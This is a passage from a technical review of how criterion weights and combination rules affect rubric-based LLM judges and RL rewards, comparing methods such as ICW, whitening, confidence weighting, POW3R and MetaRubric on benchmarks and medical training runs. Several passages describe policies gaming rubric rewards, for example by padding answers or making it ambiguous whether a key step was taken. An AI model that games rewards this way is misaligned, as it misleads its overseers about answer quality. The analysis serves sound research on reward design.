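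On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, a GPT-4o judge ranked 70.0% of 350 pairs correctly with uniform weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with whitened weights. The last two differ by only about three pairs. However, the order of the methods was the same on a collection of 10,200 human preferences (71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%), and again when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

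Whitening helped most with the longest rubrics. When Shen and colleagues let the search for new criteria run past its usual stopping point, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 66.3% with uniform weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitened ones.

The choice of criteria affected accuracy much more than the weights did. GPT-4o ranked 55.6% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly without a rubric, but only 42.9% with rubrics it had written without seeing sample answers. Replacing those rubrics with the RRD criteria, uniformly weighted, raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the best weights added another 3.

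### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

Yang and colleagues propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which replaces a single judgment about the whole list of criteria with pairwise comparisons. For each pair, a language model decides which criterion should carry more weight, or that neither should. The model sees the user's request and the full rubric but none of the answers. Its instructions are to rank anything the request specifies, such as the requested result or an explicit format rule, above generic quality, and to rank duplicates and vague umbrella criteria below specific ones.

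A language model's choice can depend on which option it reads first, so the model judges each pair in both orders. The method then fills in a matrix *A* with one row and one column per criterion:

$$a_{ij}=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if both orders favor criterion } i\\ 1/\alpha & \text{if both orders favor criterion } j\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The ratio α is a fixed number greater than 1. The model's output shows only which criterion is more important, not by how much. If the two orders disagree, the method treats the pair as equally important. The matrix is reciprocal, meaning *a<sub>ji</sub>* = 1/*a<sub>ij</sub>*.

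The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, that is, the positive solution of

$$A\,w=\lambda_{\max}\,w,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest eigenvalue. Each row of the equation makes a criterion's weight proportional to the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the other criterion's weight. A criterion therefore gains weight by winning many comparisons, and gains most from beating criteria that are themselves heavy. The mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced this technique in 1977 for ranking priorities in decisions.

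Suppose α is 3 and a rubric has one key criterion and two equally important minor ones. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3\\ \tfrac13&1&1\\ \tfrac13&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(0.6,\;0.2,\;0.2)$$

If the key criterion has weight 3 and each of two minor criteria has weight 1, an answer that meets only the key criterion scores 3/5 = 0.6, and an answer that meets only the minor ones scores 0.4. With five minor criteria, meeting only the key criterion scores 3/8 = 0.375, and meeting only the minor ones scores 0.625. The ranking reverses because there are more minor criteria, even though the model's judgments are the same.

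In general, a criterion that wins every comparison in a rubric of *K* criteria gets a weight of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+K-1}$$

The key step's criterion can outweigh all the others combined only if α is greater than *K* − 1, the same condition that applies to weights set by hand. ICW can identify the key step more reliably, but it doesn't prevent the other criteria from making up for a failure on that step.

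### The consistency check

Because the model judges each pair separately, its judgments can contradict one another. It might rank criterion 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, and no set of weights can reproduce such a cycle. A matrix is consistent if *a<sub>il</sub>* = *a<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>jl</sub>* for every three criteria. Saaty proved that λ<sub>max</sub> equals *K* for a consistent matrix and is larger for any other, so the excess measures the contradiction:

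$$CI=\frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1}$$

ICW divides this index by its average for random matrices of the same size, which gives the consistency ratio. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the model is shown its earlier judgments and reasons and compares all the pairs again. The method keeps the new matrix only if its consistency ratio is lower. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round.

With α = 3, the cycle above has an index of 0.67 and gives all three criteria equal weights. An order with no contradiction (1 above 2, 2 above 3, 1 above 3) has an index of only 0.07, but it also fails the strict test, because strict consistency would require criterion 1 to be nine times as important as criterion 3, and the matrix can only record a factor of three. Yang and colleagues therefore use the ratio as a relative measure of contradiction. They also prove that when the judgments contain no contradiction,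 the eigenvector puts the weights in the right order.

The comparisons take many queries, 870 per round for a rubric of 30 criteria, but the developer has to compute the weights only once per prompt, however many answers the policy writes.

### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues removed any existing weights from the rubrics, then used GPT-4.1 to set new ones and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to give the verdicts. RubricBench has expert-written rubrics and pairs with misleading surface features. ResearchQA contains scholarly questions, and Precise-IF tests exact compliance with instructions. RM-Chat is the chat subset of RM-Bench, and Chat-Hard is the difficult chat subset of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

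| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| Numbers from a model | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Numbers, averaged over runs | 78.0 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| Importance labels | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| Whitened (RRD) | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
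| ICW, all pairs in one query | 78.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 75.5 |
| ICW, no revision | 79.0 | 60.7 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 75.2 |
| **ICW** | **79.5** | **61.2** | **78.3** | **76.9** | **81.8** | **76.2** |

Asking a model directly for weights did only slightly better than uniform weights on four benchmarks and worse on the two chat sets. Averaging over runs and using labels each beat uniform weights on every benchmark.

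ICW did best on all six benchmarks. Removing one part of the method at a time suggests that most of the benefit comes from judging each pair separately. When the model compared all the pairs in one query, accuracy fell below that of uniform weights on JudgeBench and Chat-Hard. The consistency check mattered less, except on Chat-Hard, where ICW without revision was no better than uniform weights. MAPLE, an earlier method, also compares criteria in pairs, using several models, but it fits the weights with a Bradley–Terry model and has no consistency check. It scored below ICW on every benchmark and slightly below uniform weights on JudgeBench.

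Some of the differences are tiny. ResearchQA has 169 pairs, so ICW's gain of 2.9 points over uniform weights is a net change of five pairs. Its lead over the best alternative on ResearchQA and Chat-Hard is 0.2 points, or one pair at most. Yang and colleagues also chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which gives ICW an advantage over methods without such settings. Still, ICW beat the whitened weights on average over four benchmarks at every tested ratio from 2 upwards, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of α.

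ICW also beat uniform weights with four other judges on every benchmark, except that GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on ResearchQA fell from 58.3% to 58.0%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, set the weights almost as well as GPT-4.1 but was a much weaker judge than the alternatives. With uniform weights, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini-3.5-Flash as the judge raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 58.9% to 80.2%, about ten times the improvement from ICW with either judge.

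Yang and colleagues warn that in specialized fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge which criterion matters more. The instruction to favor what the request specifies may add to this problem. It suits the test question, which asks for the probability. But a patient who doesn't know a drug interaction is possible can't ask about it, so a criterion about the interaction might get less weight than an explicit request for bullet points.

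### Weights fitted to known rankings

If a developer has answers with known rankings, an algorithm can fit the weights to them. Fan and colleagues compared uniform, official and fitted weights on the test split of PointRubric. The official weights are 3 for the criteria that the dataset labels hard and 1 for those it labels soft. The fitted weights come from a network with only 609 parameters, which reads the judge's scores and the type of each criterion and returns one positive weight per criterion. For each training pair in which answer *a* should rank above answer *b*, the loss is

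$$\max\{0,\;1+R_b-R_a\}$$

so the network stops adjusting a pair once the better answer leads by a full point.

Fan and colleagues tested the weights in ten settings, combining two judges with five ways of transforming the judge's scores. The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly in six of these settings.

| Scores | Judge | Uniform | Official | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
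| Yes-or-no verdicts | Mistral-7B | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | Qwen3.6-27B | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Original scores | Mistral-7B | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| Original scores | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Dual-Center Clipping | Mistral-7B | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 |
| Dual-Center Clipping | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

The official weights did better than uniform weights in four of the ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. This is surprising because the test defines the correct ranking by the total under the official weights, so with a perfect judge they would rank every group correctly. With a real judge, a criterion's effect is its weight times its reward gain, and tripling the weight of a criterion that the judge handles badly mostly triples the errors. The official weights helped both judges when the verdicts were yes or no. Part of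 that gain may come from breaking ties, which are common with yes-or-no verdicts and which this test counts as failures.

The fitted weights beat uniform weights in nine settings and lost in the tenth by 0.19 points, apparently a single group. One advantage of fitting is that the network receives the judge's scores and can learn to rely less on criteria that the judge scores inaccurately. Fan and colleagues caution that fitting requires labeled data and is prone to overfitting, so the weights can reflect accidents of the training set. They didn't measure how well the weights carry over to a different dataset.

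The labels also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They came from a known formula with two weights, so the network did not have to learn what people value. Weights fitted to human choices would also reflect any preference the annotators have for lists or length.

### Weighting by the judge's confidence

All the methods so far give each criterion one weight per prompt. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, instead weight each verdict according to the judge's apparent confidence. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to calibrate confidence in new predictions.

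The judge checks each criterion six times, with six differently worded prompts that all ask the same thing. Let *v̂<sub>k</sub>* be the share of "met" verdicts, and let *ṽ<sub>k</sub>* be the majority verdict, 1 or 0. The method compares the split with about 2,000 earlier verdicts for which the right label *v\** is known. Each of these *N* calibration verdicts has an error *s<sub>i</sub>* = |*v̂<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>i</sub>\**|. Before normalization, the weight of the new verdict is

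$$\tilde w_k=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge|\hat v_k-\tilde v_k|\}}{N+1}$$

A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1. If the six prompts gave unanimous and correct verdicts on 70% of the calibration cases, a single dissenting verdict cuts the weight to about 0.3, and a closer split cuts it further.

If the calibration cases resemble the new ones, the method guarantees that few correct verdicts get a very low weight. For instance, at most 10% of all verdicts can be both correct and weighted at 0.1 or less. Pan and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't cover wrong verdicts. If a judge accepts a generic remark as the key step under all six wordings, that wrong verdict gets full weight.

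Pan and colleagues tested the method with three judges on five benchmarks, and it beat uniform weights in all 15 comparisons. Some of the gain comes from better verdicts, because a majority vote of six checks is more reliable than a single check. The table separates this effect from that of the weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Benchmark | One verdict, uniform weights | Majority verdict, uniform weights | Majority verdict, confidence weights |
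|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0 | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| ResearchQA | 63.3 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.9 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 76.6 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| Precise-IF | 62.5 | 68.2 | 75.9 |

The last two columns use the same verdicts, so the difference between them is due to the weights alone. That difference is larger than most of the gains from importance weights. As with RRD, the criteria affect accuracy more than the weights do. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human rubrics with generated ones, accuracy with uniform weights fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, and confidence weights raised it only to 51.5%.

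### Does confidence weighting favor format?

A grader can give a confident verdict on an unimportant criterion. Pan and colleagues describe format checks as nearly deterministic, and tone, helpfulness and content quality as harder to judge. If that is right, format criteria will usually get weights close to 1, and criteria that require judgment will get lower weights. In the test question, all six prompts will presumably give the same verdict on whether an answer has headings, but they may give different verdicts on whether it uses the prevalence. The method would then move weight from the key step to the headings.

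Pan and colleagues report no results by type of criterion, so they don't test this. The benchmark results are ambiguous. With DeepSeek as the judge, the largest gain was on Precise-IF, where exact, easily checked constraints often decide the winner. With the other two judges, it was on ResearchQA, where format should matter less. A direct test would only require averaging the weights separately for format criteria and for key reasoning steps.

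The formula also affects hard criteria in another way, because its weights depend on the verdicts and can therefore differ between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the polished wrong answer clearly meets the four minor criteria, but its wording is so ambiguous that the judge rejects the key step by only four votes to two, which gives that verdict a weight of, say, 0.2. The answer then scores 4/4.2 = 0.95, whereas a unanimous rejection would give it 4/5 = 0.80. A policy could therefore raise its reward by making it unclear whether it has taken the key step. An answer can even score lower than one that meets only a subset of the criteria it meets, which is impossible when both answers share one set of positive weights.

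### What fixed answers leave out

A ranking test uses a fixed set of answers, so weights that rank them correctly can still fail in training as the policy produces new answers and learns to collect more minor points. If no sampled answer contains the key step, that criterion's weight has no effect on the GRPO update. A ranking test can't detect this problem using pairs in which one answer contains the step.

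The answers that matter most for training are also the hardest to rank. In the ideal solution that Zhang and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 55 times as large as for one with a reward of 0.5. Errors among the highest-scoring answers therefore cause most of the harm to training. In their calculations, a reward that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the starting model.

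Zhang and colleagues found that rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences less often when the answers came from a stronger model. The two agreed on 66% to 70% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, depending on how the rubric was made, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. A benchmark made up mostly of easy pairs would overstate how well a set of weights guides a policy that is already good.

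JudgeBench labels the factually and logically correct answer as the better one. Several of the other benchmarks use human preferences, and people sometimes prefer the more polished answer. On those benchmarks, weights can gain accuracy by rewarding the surface features that a developer wants to discount.

Criterion weights that rank responses more accurately don't always train a better model. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, weights from a language model ranked JudgeBench pairs more accurately than uniform weights did, but produced worse policies when used in training. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 80.6% after training with the language model's weights and 81.3% after training with uniform ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 68.0% and 68.6%. These gaps are small, and the training runs used different prompts and a different judge from the ranking test.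 Whitened weights did best in both ranking and training.

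## Training runs that change only the weights

The most direct test of a set of criterion weights is to train with them. A developer trains the same model several times with the same prompts, criteria and judge, changing only the weights, and compares the resulting policies. In such runs, better weights improved models trained for general chat, but in two medical studies reweighting did little or nothing for a policy that rubric training had damaged.

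### Gains in general chat

Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on requests from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote a rubric for each request, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses against it. They compared uniform weights with three alternatives, including their own Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which derives weights from pairwise comparisons of the criteria. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests.

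| Weights | AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-3B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.71 | 30.08 | 42.14 | 27.63 | 53.41 | 72.27 |
| Uniform | 19.07 | 33.83 | 43.70 | 28.58 | 56.88 | 74.21 |
| Numbers from a model, averaged | 22.74 | 36.19 | 45.14 | 29.61 | 57.68 | 73.32 |
| Whitened | 20.42 | 36.48 | 45.81 | 29.80 | 55.99 | 74.44 |
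| **ICW** | **23.54** | **37.66** | **46.39** | **31.51** | **58.05** | **75.21** |

The study included 15 comparisons, counting the unadjusted win rates and a test of general abilities. ICW beat uniform weights in all 15 and had the best score in 14.

The extra gain from ICW doesn't seem to come from longer answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with uniform weights raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 3.8, so length accounts for much of that improvement. Switching from uniform weights to ICW added 2.6 points to the raw rate and 3.8 to the adjusted rate. For the other two models, adjusting for length barely changed the benefit of ICW.

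GPT-4.1 both set the ICW weights and judged the trained models, so the weights may partly reflect what GPT-4.1 tends to score highly. Whitened weights avoid this overlap because they are computed from the verdicts alone. On AlpacaEval, they beat uniform weights by 1.4 to 2.7 points, while ICW beat uniform weights by 2.7 to 4.5. On Arena-Hard, whitened weights did slightly worse than uniform weights with the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues report one figure for each model and method, with no error bars, so leads of a point or less may be due to chance.

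### A medical policy that reweighting did not repair

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* evaluates medical policies on two measures. Rubric coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score under HealthBench's consensus criteria, a separate set of 34 that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These cover, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both measures. On a test set labeled by physicians, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

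The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a Doubao model as the judge and three runs for each of two rewards. The first reward was the usual weighted sum. The second kept every criterion and its wording but tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a weight of −1 to the 2.6% of criteria that concerned needless tests.

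| Policy | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Original weights | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

The new weights made no detectable difference. The 0.7-point gap in appropriateness is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points. A second judge, from the same family as the training judge, gave appropriateness scores of 78.0 for the untrained model, 69.8 with the original weights and 67.0 with the new ones. These scores show less damage from training than the first judge's did, but still no benefit from reweighting.

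### Heavier weights for avoiding faults

Ryu and colleagues instead raised the weights of absence-based criteria, such as "contains no medical errors". These criteria are a rubric's main protection against false or padded answers, but they carry little weight in RubricHub. The researchers used the same policy, medical prompts and training judge as in their replication of the audit, and had the judge set the new weights while it graded.

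The judge was instructed to weight absence-based criteria so that violating one would lose the answer at least as much as it could gain by meeting more presence-based ones. The new weight could not be lower than the original, and for the most important criteria it could be several times the highest weight in the rubric. GPT-5.4 then evaluated the trained policies.

| Measure | Untrained | Original weights | Raised weights |
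|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the untrained model, RubricHub | – | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Win rate against the untrained model, HealthBench | – | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Statements both correct and necessary | 46.6% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 9,106 |

One win rate rose and the other fell, and both stayed below 10%. The answers remained almost four times as long as the untrained model's, and a slightly smaller share of their content was correct and necessary.

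The judge chose new weights for each answer separately, so the procedure may have undermined itself by raising the scores of answers whose errors the judge missed. Suppose a rubric gives 90 points for including required content and 10 for making no false claims. An answer that earns 45 of the 90 points and contains a false claim should score 45/100 = 0.45. If the judge raises the false-claims criterion to 60 points, the score falls to 45/150 = 0.30, as intended. But if the judge overlooks the false claim, the same change raises the score from 55/100 = 0.55 to 105/150 = 0.70.

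### Why the results disagree

In the chat experiment, training with uniform weights already improved every model on every measure, so better weights only had to improve a reward that worked. The medical policies, however, got worse under the original weights, and reweighting had to reverse the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split between domains, with judges preferring the trained model in dialogue and the untrained one in medicine. But none of these studies tried the same weighting method in both settings, so ICW might also have failed on the medical prompts, and the medical changes might have helped in chat.

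The size of the change is a less convincing explanation. In the first medical study, the critical criteria's share of the points rose substantially, to about 38% if all weights started equal. The size of the shift in Ryu and colleagues' weights is less clear because the judge decided case by case. Absence-based criteria hold 8.6% of the weight in RubricHub's medical rubrics, so tripling their weights would raise their share to about 22%, roughly the level in HealthBench. Their weights would have to grow more than tenfold to match the presence-based criteria. A much more extreme reweighting might therefore have worked, but it would have made the reward depend heavily on criteria that are hard for judges to check.

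Rubric length may matter, because a policy can collect more minor points from a long list. RubricHub's medical rubrics have around 30 criteria, nearly all positive. But answers can still get worse under a short rubric with graded weights. The science rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* average 7.5 criteria, with several levels of importance and some negative weights, and the policies trained on them lost 11.2 points on a general measure of appropriateness.

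Changing the weights also can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. In the edit tests, adding relevant but unrequested material to a medical answer raised its reward, and no comparable penalty offset the gain. In both medical studies, adding criteria helped more than reweighting the existing ones. One criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, and two general criteria about necessity and correctness raised Ryu and colleagues' HealthBench win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%. Neither addition completely fixed the policy. Changing how the grader combined the same criteria also helped in the first study.

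The studies also measured different things. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole answers, so ICW's gains there don't depend on the training rubric, but neither tests whether medical advice is safe. Ryu and colleagues' win rates might have been higher under other judging instructions, but that can't explain why the physicians' consensus criteria, a separate measure, also showed no benefit.

Differences in the training algorithm seem less important. Yang and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001, while the protocol-rubric runs had no such penalty. But when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one with a coefficient of 0.005, appropriateness stayed at 25.8. It recovered, to 49.3, only when the coefficient was 0.04, and at that setting the policy learned little, with coverage just 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

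The most likely explanation is that reweighting helps when the rubric already rewards mostly the right things but gives some of them too little weight. In medicine, adding material could earn the policy more reward under both the old and new weights.

### Following what the policy can learn

The weights described so far all stay fixed during training, except those that Ryu and colleagues' judge sets for each answer. But the criteria that are useful for training change as the policy improves, because a criterion has no effect on a GRPO update if every sampled answer meets it or none does.

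To measure how common such criteria are, Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of answers from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own dataset of questions about images. In each group, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every answer, and 20% to 33% by none. Together these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories. The weights people assigned were almost uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, and the verdicts on about half of the heaviest criteria didn't vary at all.

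Their method, POW3R, multiplies each original weight *w<sub>j</sub>* by a factor α*<sub>j</sub>* that starts at 1. After each pass through the training prompts, it takes the share *p<sub>j</sub>* of sampled answers that met the criterion and calculates how much the verdicts varied:

$$g_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant. The value of *g<sub>j</sub>* is highest when half of the answers meet the criterion. POW3R compares it with the weighted average *ḡ* for the criterion's category, such as reasoning or style, and sets a target for the factor:

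$$\hat\alpha_j=\text{clip}_{[0.67,\,1.5]}\left(\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{g_j}{\bar g}\right)$$

The factor then moves one fifth of the way toward the target. Finally, POW3R rescales the weights so that each category in the rubric has the same total.

Suppose the key step in the test question has a weight of 5 and shares a category with the three 2-point items. If 4 of 16 sampled answers contain the key step and 15 contain each minor item, the verdicts on the key step vary more, so the weights drift toward 5.8 for the key step and 1.7 for each minor item. The three minor items together count for 5.2, so a correct answer without them scores higher than a wrong answer with all three. Under the original weights, the correct answer would have scored lower, with 5 points against 6.

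The result is different if no answer contains the key step and half contain each minor item. The key step's weight then falls toward 3.35 and each minor item's rises toward 2.8. The lower weight has no effect until an answer contains the key step. But when a correct answer appears, it scores 3.35, less than the 5.6 for a wrong answer with two minor items. Under the original weights, the correct answer would have scored 5 and the wrong one 4. POW3R therefore favors key steps that the policy sometimes gets right and works against those it has not yet produced.

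Criteria that don't vary already have no effect on the update, so taking weight off them does nothing by itself. POW3R affects the update only when it changes the relative weights of the criteria that do vary, within or between categories.

Giving all categories the same total weight can also shift reward toward surface features. If headings were the only style criterion in the test question, this rule would raise their share of the reward from one twelfth to half. In Tyagi and colleagues' image dataset, style makes up 2.8% of the criteria, but a single style criterion counts as much as all the reasoning criteria in the same rubric combined.

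### What the moving weights added

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and averaged three runs per reward. Comparing POW3R with the category-balanced reward isolates the effect of the moving weights, because both have equal category totals but the category-balanced reward keeps every factor at 1. The table gives the average rubric score on held-out prompts.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Original weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
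|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Images, Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Moving the weights added between 0.8 and 2.2 points, about as much as balancing the categories did. The factors changed little to achieve this. For one of the image models, their average standard deviation within each category was below 0.1, although the limits would have allowed much larger changes. The same model also learned faster, reaching a validation score of 46 by step 83, compared with step 332 for the category-balanced reward. (The researchers checked only every 83 steps, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller.)

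The share of answers that met every required criterion rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the image questions. On HealthBench, it rose by 0.8 points for one model and hardly changed for the other two.

These are mostly rubric scores, so they can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubric misses. HealthBench's prompt-specific score is the same kind of measure as rubric coverage, which rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while appropriateness fell. Tyagi and colleagues also tested the image models on six outside benchmarks, which don't use the training rubrics. POW3R scored at most 0.8 points higher than the category-balanced reward on any of them, and sometimes slightly lower. That suggests POW3R didn't damage the models' ability to interpret images, but these benchmarks don't measure padding or missing advice in medical answers.

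POW3R's policies may also have stayed closer to their starting model than those in the other medical studies. Its training runs penalized moving away from that model with a coefficient of 0.1, well above the 0.04 that nearly stopped learning in the protocol-rubric experiment. Coefficients from different training setups aren't strictly comparable, but a strong penalty could have prevented the kind of collapse that the weights would otherwise have had to correct.

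### Following the policy's errors

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, instead raises the weight of criteria that the policy often fails. Each criterion belongs to one prompt, which gives too few verdicts to measure reliably how often the policy fails it, so the method pools criteria that have the same severity class and the same label. The severity classes are nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication. To assign the labels, the method pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age. The label records whether the criterion stays the same for the altered prompt or changes with the fact.

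If ω*<sub>h</sub>* is the base weight for severity class *h* and τ*<sub>g</sub>* is the adjustment for group *g*, a criterion in the group has the weight

$$w_k=\omega_h\,e^{\tau_g}$$

At the end of each training stage, a separate round of grading measures the group's error rate *L<sub>g</sub>*. The adjustment then changes according to how far that rate is from the average *L̄*, with η setting the speed:

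$$\tau_g\leftarrow\tau_g+\eta\,(L_g-\bar L)$$

Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and η is 1. If the policy fails must-haves 70% of the time and should-haves 30% of the time, and the average failure rate is 50%, the weight of a must-have rises from 4 to about 4.9 and that of a should-have falls from 2 to about 1.6.

Three constraints limit these changes. Within each label, a more severe class must keep a higher weight than a less severe one, so a must-have that the policy reliably meets can't weigh less than a should-have that it often fails. No adjustment can exceed the smallest gap between neighboring classes, so in this example a weight can at most double or halve. The average adjustment stays at zero, so the method changes the balance between groups but not the overall scale.

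The order of severity doesn't prevent should-haves from together outweighing the key step. With these base weights, the key step could approach a weight of 8 while each should-have approaches 1. The key step would then outweigh the three should-haves in the test question, but not the nine in a longer rubric. The order also applies only to criteria with the same label, so a must-have with one label could fall toward 2 while a should-have with another label rises toward 4.

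Models trained with MetaRubric were 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model, than those trained with a standard judge and GRPO on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. This result is useful evidence because PubMedQA scores don't depend on a rubric. The method also gained 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench's hard subset and 1.3 to 3.8 points on two medical benchmarks with images.

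However, these gains come from the whole method, and the weights are only one part of it. MetaRubric also limits the credit for missing or unsupported content, lowers the reward for padded answers, trains on the altered prompts, and revises unclear criteria. It adds a reward if a small model can answer factual questions from the policy's response alone. Any of these could account for much of the improvement.

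According to Ryu and colleagues, the AMARIS system (Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly revises both the criteria and their weights, keeping a record of problems during training and making changes when the same failures recur.

### Do frequent errors identify key steps?

The policy may fail a criterion because the criterion tests difficult reasoning, asks for an obscure detail that few users need, has confusing wording, or gets wrong verdicts from the judge. The error rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. In MetaRubric, the severity classes indicate how important each criterion is, and errors only adjust the emphasis within the limits those classes set. Frequent failure therefore doesn't show whether a criterion is in the wrong class.

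The audit by Mahmoud and colleagues gives a rough idea of where the weight would go. The trained policy met disclaimer and style criteria far more often than specific claims and correctness criteria, so an update that favored criteria with higher error rates would move weight toward claims and correctness, which is the right direction. But it would slightly reduce the weight on constraints, such as not inventing eligibility criteria, because the policy met those a little more often than the average type. Training had nevertheless made the policy break constraints more often, and a rule that also responded to rising error rates would catch this decline.

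If a judge wrongly credits a key step in nearly every answer, the policy appears to have mastered it, and a method that relies on those verdicts will lower that step's weight. In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, judges usually gave credit even after the required content was removed. POW3R is exposed to this problem because it uses the training judge's verdicts, and Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in them would affect how it distributes weight. MetaRubric's separate round of grading reduces the risk if that grader is more accurate than the judge used for the reward.

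POW3R and MetaRubric also change weights in opposite directions when the policy never takes a key step. POW3R lowers the weight of the criterion for that step because there is no variation to learn from, while MetaRubric raises the weight of the criterion's group because the error rate is high. Neither change can make the policy produce its first correct answer. MetaRubric's increase gives that answer a better chance of outscoring other answers once it appears, but it also raises the weight of impossible or badly written criteria in the same group.

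Adjusting the criterion weights only after there is evidence of errors may be too late. In a repeat of the medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A method that updates the weights only after a long stage or a full pass through the prompts would train with the original weights until then.

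## Training runs that change how criteria are combined

The medical studies changed the criteria's weights but still added up the weighted scores, so a policy could make up for a missed decision with minor points. A developer can also keep the criteria and change the rule that combines the judge's verdicts.

### Groups of criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics, modeled on clinical protocols. For each prompt, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. In triage, the dimensions are ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

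Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the answer meets desirable criterion *i* or avoids fault *i*, and 0 otherwise. Dimension *k* contains the set of criteria *D<sub>k</sub>*, and its weight *W<sub>k</sub>* is the sum of their absolute weights. If *W* is the total weight of all dimensions, the verdict on a dimension and the reward are

$$V_k=\prod_{i\in D_k} z_i,\qquad R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_k W_k V_k$$

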